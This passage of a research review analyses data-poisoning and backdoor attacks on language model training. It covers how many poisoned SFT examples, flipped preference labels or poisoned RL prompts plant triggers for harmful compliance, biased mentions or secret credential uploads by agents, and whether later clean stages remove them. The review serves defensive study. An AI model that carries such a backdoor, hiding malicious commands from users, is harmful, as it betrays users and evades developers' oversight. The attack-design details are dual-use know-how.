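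In every run, half of the harmful requests were poisoned. That share was clearly not enough for success by itself, because the attack did poorly with 10 poisoned examples and well with 50. But the experiments don't show whether 50 would still be enough if there were 5,000 refusals.

Real fine-tuning sets often contain far more refusals than that. OLMo 3 Instruct's fine-tuning set contains about 110,000 safety examples. Even if only a tenth of those were refusals, they would outnumber 50 poisoned examples by more than 200 to one.

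Sanderson and colleagues came closer to these conditions, with 90 poisoned examples and 4,410 clean refusals, or 49 refusals per poisoned example. The attack still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time before any later training stage. A large majority of refusals therefore doesn't necessarily prevent a backdoor, though it may raise the number of poisoned examples required. The gap between their 90 examples and the 30 or so for Llama doesn't measure the effect of the extra refusals, because they kept the total number of refusals fixed and used different models and an ordinary English sentence as the trigger.

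The German experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo gives better evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed can stay constant as competing data grows. All its clean examples were questions with English answers, so the number of examples teaching the model to answer in English rose from about 900 to more than 99,900. The attacker still needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples. However, a model has no safety training against speaking German, and refusals might compete more strongly with harmful compliance than English answers do with German ones.

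The clean data had little effect, probably because the trigger appeared only in the poisoned examples, so no clean example directly contradicted them. An attack that used a common phrase as its trigger would be more vulnerable to clean data, because some clean examples would show the correct response to that phrase.

### Different behaviours need different counts

The highest requirement comes from an attack on AI agents that run commands on a user's computer. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to carry out software tasks normally until the date in its system message reached 2026. From then on, it added a command that uploaded the user's credentials to an outside server, without mentioning this in its reply. They made two training examples from each of a set of ordinary conversations, a clean one with an earlier year and a poisoned one with the year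 2026 and the extra command.

The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B 161 times, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the model ran the malicious command on at least 90 percent of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when poison made up almost half the data. Runs commonly met it from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

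This is good evidence that a high share can't make up for too few examples, but weaker evidence that share doesn't matter. Pallakonda and colleagues grouped the runs by poison rate and found no steady trend, because the backdoor was installed in 22 of 48 runs at rates of 25 to 35 percent but only 6 of 17 at 35 to 45 percent. That dip could easily be chance, and over the whole range, the proportion of successful runs rose from 0 of 18 below 15 percent to 4 of 4 above 65 percent.

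Count and share are hard to separate in this experiment because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Every run with a poison rate below 25 percent had at most about 1,060 poisoned examples, so a low rate always came with a low count. The researchers concluded that a larger clean dataset does not protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples. That may be true, but they did not test whether 2,000 poisoned examples would still work in a dataset of 200,000, a rate of 1 percent.

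A number of poisoned examples that was enough in one run was not always enough in another. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples differed only in their random seed, yet their attack success rates ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent. The training loss was almost the same in all four, so neither the attacker nor the developer could have used it to tell which attacks had worked.

At the other extreme, Sun and colleagues had considerable success with 10 poisoned examples. Their attack made a model mention a particular kind of name, place, animal or year whenever it wrote a poem. Across 12 models and 16 versions of the attack, the average success rate was 38.8 percent. With the most effective version for each model, the success rate exceeded 70 percent on 11 of the 12 models and reached 91.5 percent on one.

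At this fixed count, the details of the poison made a large difference. Poisoned poems that mentioned one chosen word five times gave an average success rate of 57.7 percent, compared with 26 percent for a single mention. The average also depended on the task, falling to 22 percent when the model expanded a summary into a story and to 12.3 percent when it wrote a story from supplied facts, which left less room for unrelated additions.

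Sun and colleagues tried 20 poisoned examples only on the story task with supplied facts, using one model. The success rate rose in seven of eight versions of the attack when the count doubled from 10 to 20. It rose from 4.8 to 28.6 percent for a person's name that appeared five times in each example, but fell from 19.6 to 9 percent for a place mentioned once. Because the set of clean examples stayed at 1,000, doubling the count also nearly doubled the share of poisoned examples, so the experiment can't separate the effects of count and share.

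The clean training examples also came from 20 other tasks and included no poems, so none of them directly competed with the poisoned ones. A dataset with thousands of ordinary poems would probably be harder to poison. We therefore can't infer much from Sun and colleagues' 10 examples about poisoning a large mixture that covers the same task, but they are a reasonable guide to what could happen when a small company downloads a specialised dataset.

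The training method could also change the number of poisoned examples needed. Most of Sun and colleagues' experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added weights instead of the original ones. The average success rate was 43.1 percent with LoRA and only 4.7 percent with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. They suggest that full fine-tuning spreads the poison's effect too thinly. But they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning, and the results for Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo suggest that the lower rate alone could have weakened the attack considerably.

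| Study | Behaviour | Poison count and result | Passes through the data | Clean examples of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Mention a chosen kind of name, place, animal or year in poems | 10 gave 38.8% on average, 91.5% at best | 6 | None |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama | Comply with harmful requests | About 30 for 80% | 1 | One refusal per poisoned example |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Answer in German | 50 to 90 for 80% | 1 | About 900 to 99,900 |
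| Sanderson and colleagues | Comply with harmful requests | 90 gave over 90% | 1 | 4,410 refusals |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Upload credentials secretly | None succeeded below 750; common from about 1,000 | 2 | 795 to 3,181 |

The counts differ about a hundredfold, and the table doesn't show how much of this is due to the behaviour itself. The count may depend partly on whether the model already knows how to do what the attacker wants. A pretrained model can usually answer harmful requests, and safety training only makes it less likely to do so. The secret upload, by contrast, required the model to reproduce a specific command it had never seen. Hillel and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for their results with user ratings.

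The trigger could also affect how many poisoned examples an attack needs. Three strange words at the end of a request are easy to tell apart from ordinary text. A change of year in the system message is less distinctive, because the clean conversations also contain a year in the same place. Pallakonda and colleagues used only one trigger and one command, so their experiment can't show whether the trigger or the command made the attack need so many examples.

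These differences could determine whether someone who writes fine-tuning data can carry out an attack. An average InstructGPT contractor was responsible for about 320 fine-tuning prompts, so they could have supplied any of the first four amounts in the table but not the 750 or more examples for the secret upload.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clean data can help an attacker by teaching the model when not to show the planted behaviour. In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment, when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors stayed hidden, meaning that the model ran the malicious command on no more than 2 percent of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed hidden, and many of the other models ran the command without the trigger so often that a developer would probably have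 noticed.

Sometimes poison has almost no effect until someone adds clean data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Homeopathic Learning* using subliminal learning, in which a teacher model passes a habit to a student model through data that seems unrelated to the habit. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael.

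The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written without the instruction about German, for users with other names or no name. This lowered the poison rate from 100 percent to 4.8 percent. After training on this mixture, the student responded in German to 72 percent of prompts mentioning Michael and to none of the prompts without the name.

Extra training time doesn't explain the change. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the mixture took still produced no German. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones gave a success rate of at most 4 percent. When the researchers kept the total at 30,000 examples and varied the poison rate, the average success rate peaked at 58.7 percent with 30 percent poison and was zero with 100 percent. A second set of runs with 30 percent poison gave 36.7 percent, so the position and height of the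 peak are uncertain.

Clarke and colleagues found the same effect without a teacher model. They trained Qwen3-8B to give a user called Michael obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, and to give other users names from the same book that are still in use. When the model was trained only on 600 examples with obsolete names, it answered 8.1 percent of Michael's general questions in a nineteenth-century manner. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9 percent.

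Their explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned data could associate German with either the task (continuing a list of numbers) or the trigger (the name Michael), because every poisoned example contains both. The task takes up much more of the prompt than the name, so associating German with the task requires a smaller adjustment to the model. But the test questions are ordinary conversation without such lists, so this association has no visible effect. The clean lists show that the task doesn't lead to German, which leaves the name as the better explanation.

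Clarke and colleagues express this idea in a simple regression model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/K + c/(a + qM))

L is the fraction of the teacher's habit that the student shows when the trigger is present, K is the number of poisoned examples, and M is the number of clean examples. The value q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for an exact match. The constant a represents the model's resistance to learning an association with the task, and it is much smaller than c, which represents the resistance to learning an association with the trigger.

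With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3 percent for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises the result to 76 percent, close to the measured 72 percent. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), the result stays at 3 percent.

Experiments supported the prediction about unrelated data. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. When they replaced half, the effect weakened but remained. But the clean data doesn't always have to match so closely. In another experiment, the poisoned examples were answers that cheated on simple tasks, under a system prompt that encouraged cheating. The researchers measured how often the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions under the same prompt. The rate was 6.7 percent with poison alone, 15.7 percent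 with honest answers to similar tasks added, and 9.7 percent with general instructions added. Adding maths problems did not raise it.

The formula predicts the minimum poison count less well. For 400 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones, it predicts German answers 21 percent of the time, but the model never answered in German. The average rate at the end of training was 18 percent with 500 poisoned lists and 70 percent with 1,500. Results near 500 were erratic, and several repeat runs produced no German. The formula also implies that poison alone can never have much effect, but another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data.

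Near this minimum, adding too much clean data weakened the attack again. With 500 poisoned lists, two runs with 25,000 clean lists reached 10 and 24 percent at their best, while two with 200,000 reached 0 and 2 percent. The researchers connect this to the average number of poisoned examples per batch, which fell from 2.5 to 0.3. But 1,500 poisoned lists still gave 42 to 62 percent with as many as 400,000 clean ones, even though most batches then contained no poison. An attack with well over the minimum number of poisoned examples can therefore succeed at a share that is too low for an attack near the minimum.

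This batch effect does not hold for all backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that about 50 poisoned examples worked in a set of 100,000, where a batch of 32 would contain 0.016 of them on average. In their pretraining experiments, putting more poisoned examples in each batch increased the number needed, possibly because the model then made fewer updates on poisoned data. Their fine-tuning examples stated the desired answer openly, while the number lists carried only a faint trace of the German habit, which clean updates may override more easily.

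If a dataset publisher or data vendor supplies poisoned data, a developer could train a model on that data alone, find nothing wrong, and later create the backdoor by mixing in trusted data. The evidence so far comes only from small models, mostly fine-tuned with LoRA, and the clean data usually had to resemble the poison. Still, a failed attack on an undiluted dataset doesn't prove that the same examples are harmless in a mixture.

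### General damage depends more on share

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything competes with nearly all the clean data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* by Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) examines this kind of damage. They trained language models on text with a controlled fraction of corrupted tokens and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The proportional increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed a power law:

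Δ ≈ C × p^a

Here p is the poison rate, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Cutting the poison rate to a tenth cuts the damage to a tenth if a is 1, and to a hundredth if a is 2. The number of poisoned examples enters the formula only through p.

The theory first explains why a might be 2. Training on a mixture minimises (1 − p) times the average loss on clean data plus p times the average loss on poison. For small p, the poison shifts the model's parameters by an amount proportional to p. Since the clean model was at the minimum of the clean-data loss, where the curve is flat, this shift raises that loss by an amount proportional to p².

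That argument assumes smooth loss functions and a model that has reached its best possible parameters. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, so Halder and colleagues looked for a way the assumptions could fail. Their explanation assumes data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples during training loses some of this information, but allowing them more influence also gives the poison more influence. The best compromise changes with the poison rate and can produce a fractional exponent.

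In the simplified model, damage is proportional to the poison rate raised to an exponent that depends on q, a number describing how rare extreme examples are. The exponent is q/(q + 2) when the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and 2 − 2/q when examples are so plentiful that the number of parameters hardly matters. If q is 4, the exponents are about 0.67 and 1.5, so cutting the poison rate to a tenth would reduce the damage by a factor of about 5 in the first case and 32 in the second.

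Suppose an attacker has placed 1,000 bad examples in a set of 10,000, a rate of 10 percent. If the developer adds clean data until the set reaches a million, the rate falls to 0.1 percent. With an exponent of 1, general damage would be a hundred times smaller. According to the formula fitted to Llama's results, the same dilution would make almost no difference to a harmful-compliance backdoor planted with 1,000 examples.

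No experiment has yet shown this contrast in fine-tuning. Halder and colleagues studied pretraining, used higher poison rates than most backdoor experiments, and did not measure whether any backdoor worked. The constants in their power law changed with model size and during training, so the share alone doesn't determine the damage. A direct test would keep the number of poisoned fine-tuning examples fixed, add clean data, and measure both whether the backdoor works and how well the model performs in general.

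## Can one annotator's share of preference labels corrupt the final model?

One annotator can supply enough false labels to corrupt a reward model, but usually not enough to corrupt the assistant trained with it. In the best-known experiment, corrupting the assistant took about 5 percent of the preference pairs, twice the share an average InstructGPT contractor labeled. A later attack on DPO worked with 0.5 percent, but the attacker chose those pairs from the whole dataset, and an annotator sees only a small part of it. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks uses no preference labels, but 200 malicious prompts were enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained that way.

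### The SUDO experiment

Rando and Tramèr imagined an annotator who writes harmful prompts, ends each with the word "SUDO", and marks the more harmful of two responses as better. The annotator hopes the finished assistant will obey any harmful request containing the word, including requests unlike those in the training data. To simulate this, they took Anthropic's harmlessness data, added "SUDO" to the end of randomly selected prompts, and swapped the preferred and rejected responses for those prompts.

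They fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the preferred responses, trained reward models on the pairs, and then used PPO to train the assistants. They tested each reward model on about 2,200 pairs, counting how often it gave the safer response the higher score. Without poison, the smaller reward model was right 73 percent of the time and the larger one 76 percent, whether or not the prompt contained the trigger. With 212 poisoned pairs (0.5 percent) in the training data, accuracy on triggered prompts fell to 42.5 and 45.1 percent. Accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed.

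If a reward model agrees with the human labels 73 percent of the time, reversing all its choices after the trigger would lower its accuracy to 27 percent, not zero. By this standard, 212 pairs took the smaller model about two-thirds of the way to a complete reversal.

To test the assistants, the researchers gave them 224 prompts with and without the trigger, and had an unpoisoned reward model score the responses.

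| Poison rate | Poisoned pairs | Accuracy of the smaller reward model with the trigger | Backdoor in the assistant after one epoch of PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 425 | 42.3% | No |
| 3% | 1,276 | 38.2% | No |
| 4% | 1,701 | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 2,127 | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 4,253 | 27.2% | Yes, stronger |

The threshold was the same for both sizes of assistant. A second epoch of PPO lowered it to 3 percent, although the resulting backdoor was weaker than the one from 5 percent poison and a single epoch. Poisoning only conversations about murder also lowered it to 3 percent, but the resulting backdoor worked well on that topic and poorly on others.

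Rando and Tramèr took the result of the second epoch as a sign that the poison rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model is trained on. The assistant was trained on about 2,550 triggered prompts in that run, compared with about 2,130 in the more successful run at 5 percent. But the reward model for the second-epoch run had also been trained on less poison, which could explain the weaker backdoor. The researchers never changed the size of the dataset, so we don't know whether 2,100 pairs would still be enough if it were ten times as large.

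### How 5 percent compares with an annotator's share

An average InstructGPT contractor's 2.5 percent share would be about 1,060 pairs in this dataset. By corrupting all of them, a contractor could have made the reward model favour the harmful response on roughly 60 percent of triggered test pairs, but the assistant would probably have stayed safe. Two contractors working together would have had enough labels for a general backdoor. One of Anthropic's prolific crowdworkers, whose average share was 4 percent, would have had too few for a general backdoor but enough for the one about murder.

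Rando and Tramèr thought the poison rates needed for an attack to survive PPO were probably impractical, even under assumptions that favoured the attacker. They assumed that one person writes the prompt and judges the responses, that nobody checks for malicious labels, and that PPO reuses the prompts from the preference data. Anthropic's process fitted these assumptions, but InstructGPT's PPO prompts all came from customers, so a contractor's trigger would hardly ever have appeared during PPO.

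The experiment made the attack harder in one respect. The researchers had to use prompts and responses Anthropic had already collected, whereas a real annotator could try prompts on the developer's current model and keep those that drew harmful responses.

### Why PPO resists what the reward model learns

An annotator labels the examples that train the reward model. During PPO, the assistant generates its own responses, and the annotator can't edit or label them. The poisoned reward model can reward a harmful response to a triggered prompt only if the assistant generates one.

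More poison helps the attacker in two ways. It puts more triggered prompts into PPO, which gives the assistant more chances to write a harmful response, and it increases the margin by which the reward model prefers such responses. Accuracy doesn't measure this margin, so a reward model that scores the harmful response 0.1 points higher gets the same accuracy as one that scores it 0.5 points higher, even though the two can affect the assistant very differently.

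In theory, reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference between their rewards and β is the strength of the penalty. If the SFT model complies with 1 percent of harmful requests and β is 0.1, a Δ of 0.1 in favor of complying would raise compliance to only 2.7 percent, while a Δ of 0.5 would raise it to 60 percent. In practice, PPO may not reach these rates, because it learns only from responses the model samples during training.

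### DPO removes only part of this protection

With randomly chosen poison, DPO was harder to corrupt than a reward model. This is surprising because the poisoned pairs in DPO contain the harmful responses, so training can make such a response more likely before the assistant has ever generated one.

In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train three 7-billion-parameter models on the same harmlessness data (42,537 pairs by their count). When they picked pairs at random, added a trigger and swapped the responses, they had to poison 4 to 5 percent of the data for the attack to work, a similar share to what Rando and Tramèr needed with PPO.

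They needed far less when they chose the pairs carefully. They first trained a model on the clean data and calculated this margin for every pair:

m = β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))

Here π is the model after DPO, π₀ is the reference model that DPO started from, y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the rejected response. A large margin means the clean model has learned a strong preference for y⁺. The researchers poisoned the pairs with the largest margins, since reversing them would contradict the clean model's preferences most.

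GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. After five epochs, Llama 2 scored 3.42 with 212 selected pairs and 2.26 with 212 random ones. Matching the selected pairs took about 1,700 random ones, or 4 percent, which gave a score of 3.43. The advantage depended on the long training, because after two epochs Llama 2 scored only 2.09 with the 212 selected pairs. Mistral needed more poison. A clean reward model, used here instead of GPT-4, scored its harmfulness at 1.62 with 0.5 percent selected poison and 4.57 with 1 percent.

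A model can also learn the poisoned preference without acting on it. In one experiment, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10 percent of the preference pairs to try to make models express negative views of AI whenever the subject came up. The models learned this preference through DPO, but it only partly carried over to their answers to new prompts. This may be because DPO compares two particular responses, so a harmful answer can become more likely than one specific refusal while hundreds of other refusals remain more likely than the harmful answer.

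### Attackers who write the responses

Some experiments let the attacker control the text of the responses as well as the labels. An annotator who chooses between two answers from a model can't control the text, but a dataset publisher or data vendor could.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tried to make models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They had GPT-4o-mini work the target term into the preferred response and added the question "What do you think?" to the prompt as a trigger. They poisoned 3 percent of Anthropic's preference data (about 4,800 pairs if they used all of the roughly 160,000) and trained 22 models with DPO.

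At the same poison rate, the increase in mentions, averaged over the four subjects, ranged from 0.7 percentage points for one model to 82 for another. Larger models were not consistently safer. The increase also varied by subject. In Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, mentions of Trump rose by 96 points after the trigger, but mentions of Tesla rose by only 4. An experiment on one model and one subject could therefore make a 3 percent poison rate look like a serious threat or a negligible one.

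*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack without a trigger, meant to make the model praise or criticise a target such as Coca Cola or Pfizer in its ordinary answers. The experiments added 3,500 poisoned pairs to 349,000 pairs taken from Reddit discussions (1 percent), and 2,000 poisoned pairs to 44,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs (4.6 percent). Some poisoned pairs ranked a response with the desired opinion above an ordinary one, and others taught the reward model to reject the opposite opinion.

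The share of tests in which the reward model chose the attacker's response over the originally preferred one rose from 22 to 88 percent on Anthropic's data and from 65 to 90 percent on the Reddit data. The researchers then trained the assistant with best-of-N, in which the assistant writes 32 answers to each prompt and learns to imitate the one the reward model scores highest. In most of the experiments, one round of this training at least doubled how often the assistant gave the opinion the attacker wanted.

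The 1 percent rate for the Reddit data understates the attack, because the researchers also put 2,000 of the poisoned responses into the SFT data. SFT used only one response per prompt, so these made up 5.1 percent of the SFT examples. The attack became less effective when the reward model and the assistant were trained on separate data, which suggests that some of its effect came from poisoning both.

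### Attackers who can only flip labels

When an annotator flips labels at random, without adding a trigger, the effect is small, probably because preference data already contains many honest disagreements. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) flipped about 5,100 labels, or 5 percent of a safety dataset of about 102,000 pairs. The safety score of a reward model with 1 billion parameters was 92.8 percent with the flips and 92.3 percent without them.

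Carefully chosen flips did much more damage. Shi and colleagues trained a reward model on the clean data and found 32 safety-related features in its internal activity. They then flipped the labels on the pairs where these features differed most between the two responses. The safety score fell to 83.1 percent with 0.5 percent of the labels flipped, and to 71.8 percent with 5 percent flipped. The score for ordinary chat stayed high, so a developer who checked only chat would have missed the attack. Shi and colleagues tested only reward models, and the results with PPO show that damage to a reward model doesn't always reach the assistant trained with it.

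Pathmanathan and colleagues found that attacks on DPO without a trigger needed 25 percent of the labels even with careful selection, and 50 percent without careful selection. They called this impractical in a real-world setting. A quarter of their dataset is about 10,600 pairs, ten times an average InstructGPT contractor's share.

The attacker may need fewer flips for a less ambitious goal than making the model harmful. *RLHFPoison* (2023) introduced RankPoison, which chooses flips that make the assistant write longer answers. It lengthened answers more than random flips did and preserved the model's safety, while random flips made answers more harmful. Length is an easy target because it is easy to see and the longer response in a pair may be nearly as good as the shorter one.

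### Can an annotator choose the best labels to flip?

In the most efficient attacks, the attacker chooses from every pair in the dataset, but an annotator can corrupt only the pairs that the employer assigns. If tasks are assigned at random, an InstructGPT contractor with a 2.5 percent share would receive about five of the 212 pairs that Pathmanathan and colleagues selected, and one of Anthropic's prolific workers would receive about eight.

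An annotator could instead poison the best 212 of their own pairs. But for the contractor with 1,060 pairs, these would be the best fifth of a small sample, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned the best 0.5 percent of the whole dataset. None of these studies tested an attacker with so few pairs to choose from, so the required number probably lies between their figures for selected and random pairs.

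The attacker also has to calculate the margins, which requires a model trained on the clean data. Anyone can do this with a public dataset, but an annotator on a private project would have to use similar data and guess which model the developer was training. A wrong guess could lead the annotator to flip the wrong pairs. The best pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma, while Mistral and Gemma shared 22 percent of theirs. An annotator could also rely on judgement and flip the labels where one response was obviously dangerous. Rando and Tramèr tried a similar approach, poisoning the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness, but overall it worked about as well on reward models as random selection.

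*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) studies how few label flips an attack needs. Different sets of flips can teach a reward model the same thing, especially when the dataset has many more pairs than the model has features for judging them. The paper's method takes an existing attack and searches for a smaller set of flips that should have the same effect.

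They started with RankPoison at a rate of 5 percent. The method reduced the number of flipped labels by 8 to 13 percent on a dataset of 73,907 pairs and by 20 to 30 percent on Anthropic's 160,800 pairs. It gave no reduction on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, where the models had more features than there were training pairs. The reduced attacks were sometimes weaker. On Anthropic's data, the original attack made Phi-3.5-mini's answers 55 percent longer, while the reduced attack made them 27 percent longer.

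Kusaka and colleagues describe the attacker as an annotator but assume this person can see all the labelled data and flip any label. Even with 30 percent fewer flips, the attack would need about 5,600 on Anthropic's data, and a worker with 4 percent of the tasks would receive only about 225 of those pairs. Choosing the best flips is much more realistic for a vendor or an intruder who can edit the finished dataset.

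### The minimum number of flips

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) derives a simple lower bound for DPO. The attacker wants training to end at particular parameters, θ†. The gradient g† of the clean-data loss at θ† isn't zero, so training on clean data would move away from θ†. The attacker's label flips must cancel g† exactly.

In their simplified model, each flip changes the gradient by a fixed amount whose size is at most 2β, where β is DPO's usual constant. The number of flips K must therefore satisfy

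K ≥ ‖g†‖ / (2β)

where ‖g†‖ is the length of the gradient. If β is 0.1 and the gradient has length 100, the attacker needs at least 500 flips. The real number could be much higher, because the changes from different flips may point in the wrong directions, and for some targets no set of flips works.

The bound assumes that the model scores each response as a weighted sum of fixed features, and that each response's feature vector has length at most 1. A real language model's features change during training, so a developer can't use the bound to calculate how many false labels a commercial model would tolerate.

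The bound still helps show whether the number or the share of flips matters. The gradient g† is a sum over all the training pairs, so doubling the dataset with similar clean pairs roughly doubles both the gradient and the minimum number of flips. For an attacker who can only flip labels, the bound therefore behaves like a minimum share. This changes with a new trigger, because clean pairs that lack the trigger contribute nothing to the gradient for its features. Adding more of them gives the attacker little extra to cancel. This fits the evidence from fine-tuning that a backdoor can need roughly the same number of examples in a much larger dataset. However, an annotator who can't edit prompts can't use a trigger of their own.

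Yang and colleagues also cite a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues (2025) of attackers who add new preference pairs. In this analysis, the number of added pairs needed to mislead the model grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. Most experiments with preference data have used a dataset of fixed size, so they haven't tested this prediction.

Yang and colleagues ran small experiments, with 7 flips among 50 pairs and 10 among 401. They first chose the flips, then calculated the target those flips would produce and checked whether their algorithms could recover them. The results show that an attacker with full knowledge can find a suitable set of flips, but they don't show how many flips it would take to make an assistant dangerous.

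### Training on automatically checked answers

When automatic checks replace preference labels, an attacker has no labels to flip but can still poison the tasks. Poison can also enter when untrusted computers generate some of the model's answers during training, a risk that Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge but do not study.

Guo and colleagues added 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 maths problems, 10,000 programming problems or 13,000 science questions, a rate of 1.5 to 2.4 percent. Each poisoned prompt combined an ordinary problem with a harmful request, and was designed so that a refusal would usually leave the problem unanswered too. The checker scored only the answer to the problem, so rewarding correct answers also rewarded the model for complying with the harmful request.

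After training, five models gave harmful responses to 60 to 76 percent of triggered requests, compared with 11 to 26 percent for models trained only on clean tasks. Without the trigger, they were about as safe as the clean models. The number of poisoned prompts mattered much more than their share, since training on the 200 poisoned prompts alone gave similar results to mixing them with thousands of clean tasks. However, the clean tasks covered maths, science and programming, so they taught the models nothing about refusing harmful requests. A training set that also rewarded refusals might be harder to poison.

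The count of 200 also depends on careful selection. Guo and colleagues tried candidate prompts on several Llama 3 models and kept those that sometimes led to a correct answer together with a harmful response. Without this check, success on one benchmark fell from 72 to 26 percent, not far above the original model's 17 percent. A task supplier could select prompts this way, unlike an annotator choosing labels, because the supplier writes the prompts and can test any number of them on public models before submitting the best.

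In a comparison of training methods, 50 poisoned SFT examples worked about as well as 200 poisoned prompts with automatic rewards, with success rates of 67 and 69 percent. But the backdoor from automatic rewards carried over better to new kinds of harmful task, where it succeeded 82 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for 200 poisoned SFT examples. Poisoning both a reward model and the training that follows it was the least effective method, which agrees with Rando and Tramèr's experience.

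A supplier could easily reach these numbers. Two hundred prompts would be 0.7 percent of the 29,405 programming problems used for Rufus-Air, and a single publisher supplied half of those problems. The prompts might also pass a difficulty filter, since they produce both right and wrong answers. A content filter would be more likely to catch them, because a harmful request looks out of place in a set of maths problems. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger is a long instruction, which also makes it easier to detect.

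Guo and colleagues left the checkers unchanged, so we can't infer from their figure of 200 how many rigged tests a supplier would need to teach a model a behavior such as writing insecure code.

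## If the attacker reaches only one training stage, do later clean stages undo the attack?

Later clean training can remove a backdoor planted with a small amount of poison, especially if that training teaches the opposite behaviour. In one set of experiments, poisoned fine-tuning data made models comply with more than 90 percent of triggered harmful requests, but clean DPO or PPO afterwards brought the rate close to zero. Reinforcement learning that only rewards finished tasks has much less effect. An attacker who poisons two stages with the same trigger can succeed even when the poison in either stage would fail alone.

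Later clean stages matter because an annotator or dataset publisher can often poison only one dataset, and the developer may then train on several others. Most of the fine-tuning experiments measured the attack's success straight after the poisoned stage, so they don't show how much of the effect remains in the finished model.

### Clean preference training after poisoned fine-tuning

Sanderson and colleagues tracked the poison's effect through later training stages in Llama 3 8B and in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They corrupted some of the 4,500 refusals in the SFT data, then trained the models on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs with DPO or PPO. They tested each model on 250 new harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and checked by inspection whether it complied.

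When the preference data was clean, the attack success rate fell to near zero in all four models. The SFT data contained only 22 or 23 poisoned refusals in the DPO experiments and 90 in the PPO experiments. In Qwen3 1.7B, even 180 poisoned refusals had no effect after clean DPO. Even if the attack fails on all 250 test requests, its true success rate could still be about 1 percent, which might be enough for an attacker who can try many times.

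The preference data was well suited to removing this backdoor. It held about 42,500 pairs about harmlessness, or nearly 1,900 for each poisoned example in the smallest attack. Developers train on such data, so the test is realistic for attacks on refusals. It is weak evidence about a model that has learned to recommend a brand, since harmlessness pairs rarely train a model on anything related to brands.

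### Poison in two stages

Sanderson and colleagues then poisoned both stages with the same trigger. These are the results for Qwen3 1.7B with DPO, with the pair counts worked out from the stated rates:

| Poisoned refusals in SFT | Poisoned pairs in DPO | ASR after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 180 (4%) | None | 0% |
| None | About 640 (1.5%) | 92.8% |
| None | About 850 (2%) | 100% |
| 22 or 23 (0.5%) | About 425 (1%) | 100% |
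| 90 (2%) | About 213 (0.5%) | 60.8% |

The paper treats the last row as a larger budget than the one above it, but the last row has fewer poisoned examples (about 300, compared with 450). The attacker also moved poison out of DPO, the final stage, where it seems to have had the most effect.

Sanderson and colleagues use "single-attacker illusion" for cases where each attack looks harmless when tested separately but the combination works. The name fits their PPO results better than their DPO results, since 640 poisoned pairs were enough for the DPO attack to work without poisoned SFT data. With PPO, poisoning 5 percent of the reward model's pairs had almost no effect by itself, but combining it with poisoned SFT data made the larger models comply with triggered requests. The combination failed on Qwen3 1.7B even with 10 percent of the pairs poisoned. The paper labels its grid of PPO results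 as Qwen 1.7B, but the grid includes successful attacks, so the label is probably wrong.

The combination probably works because PPO can only reinforce harmful responses that the assistant already writes. These experiments set the drift penalty β to 0.3, so if the poisoned reward model scores compliance 1 point higher than refusal, the odds of complying should rise by a factor of e^(1/0.3), or about 28. A model that complies 0.1 percent of the time would then comply only 2.7 percent of the time, while one that starts at 90 percent would rise above 99 percent. A clean reward model that scores refusal 2 points higher would instead lower the rate from 90 percent to about 1 percent.

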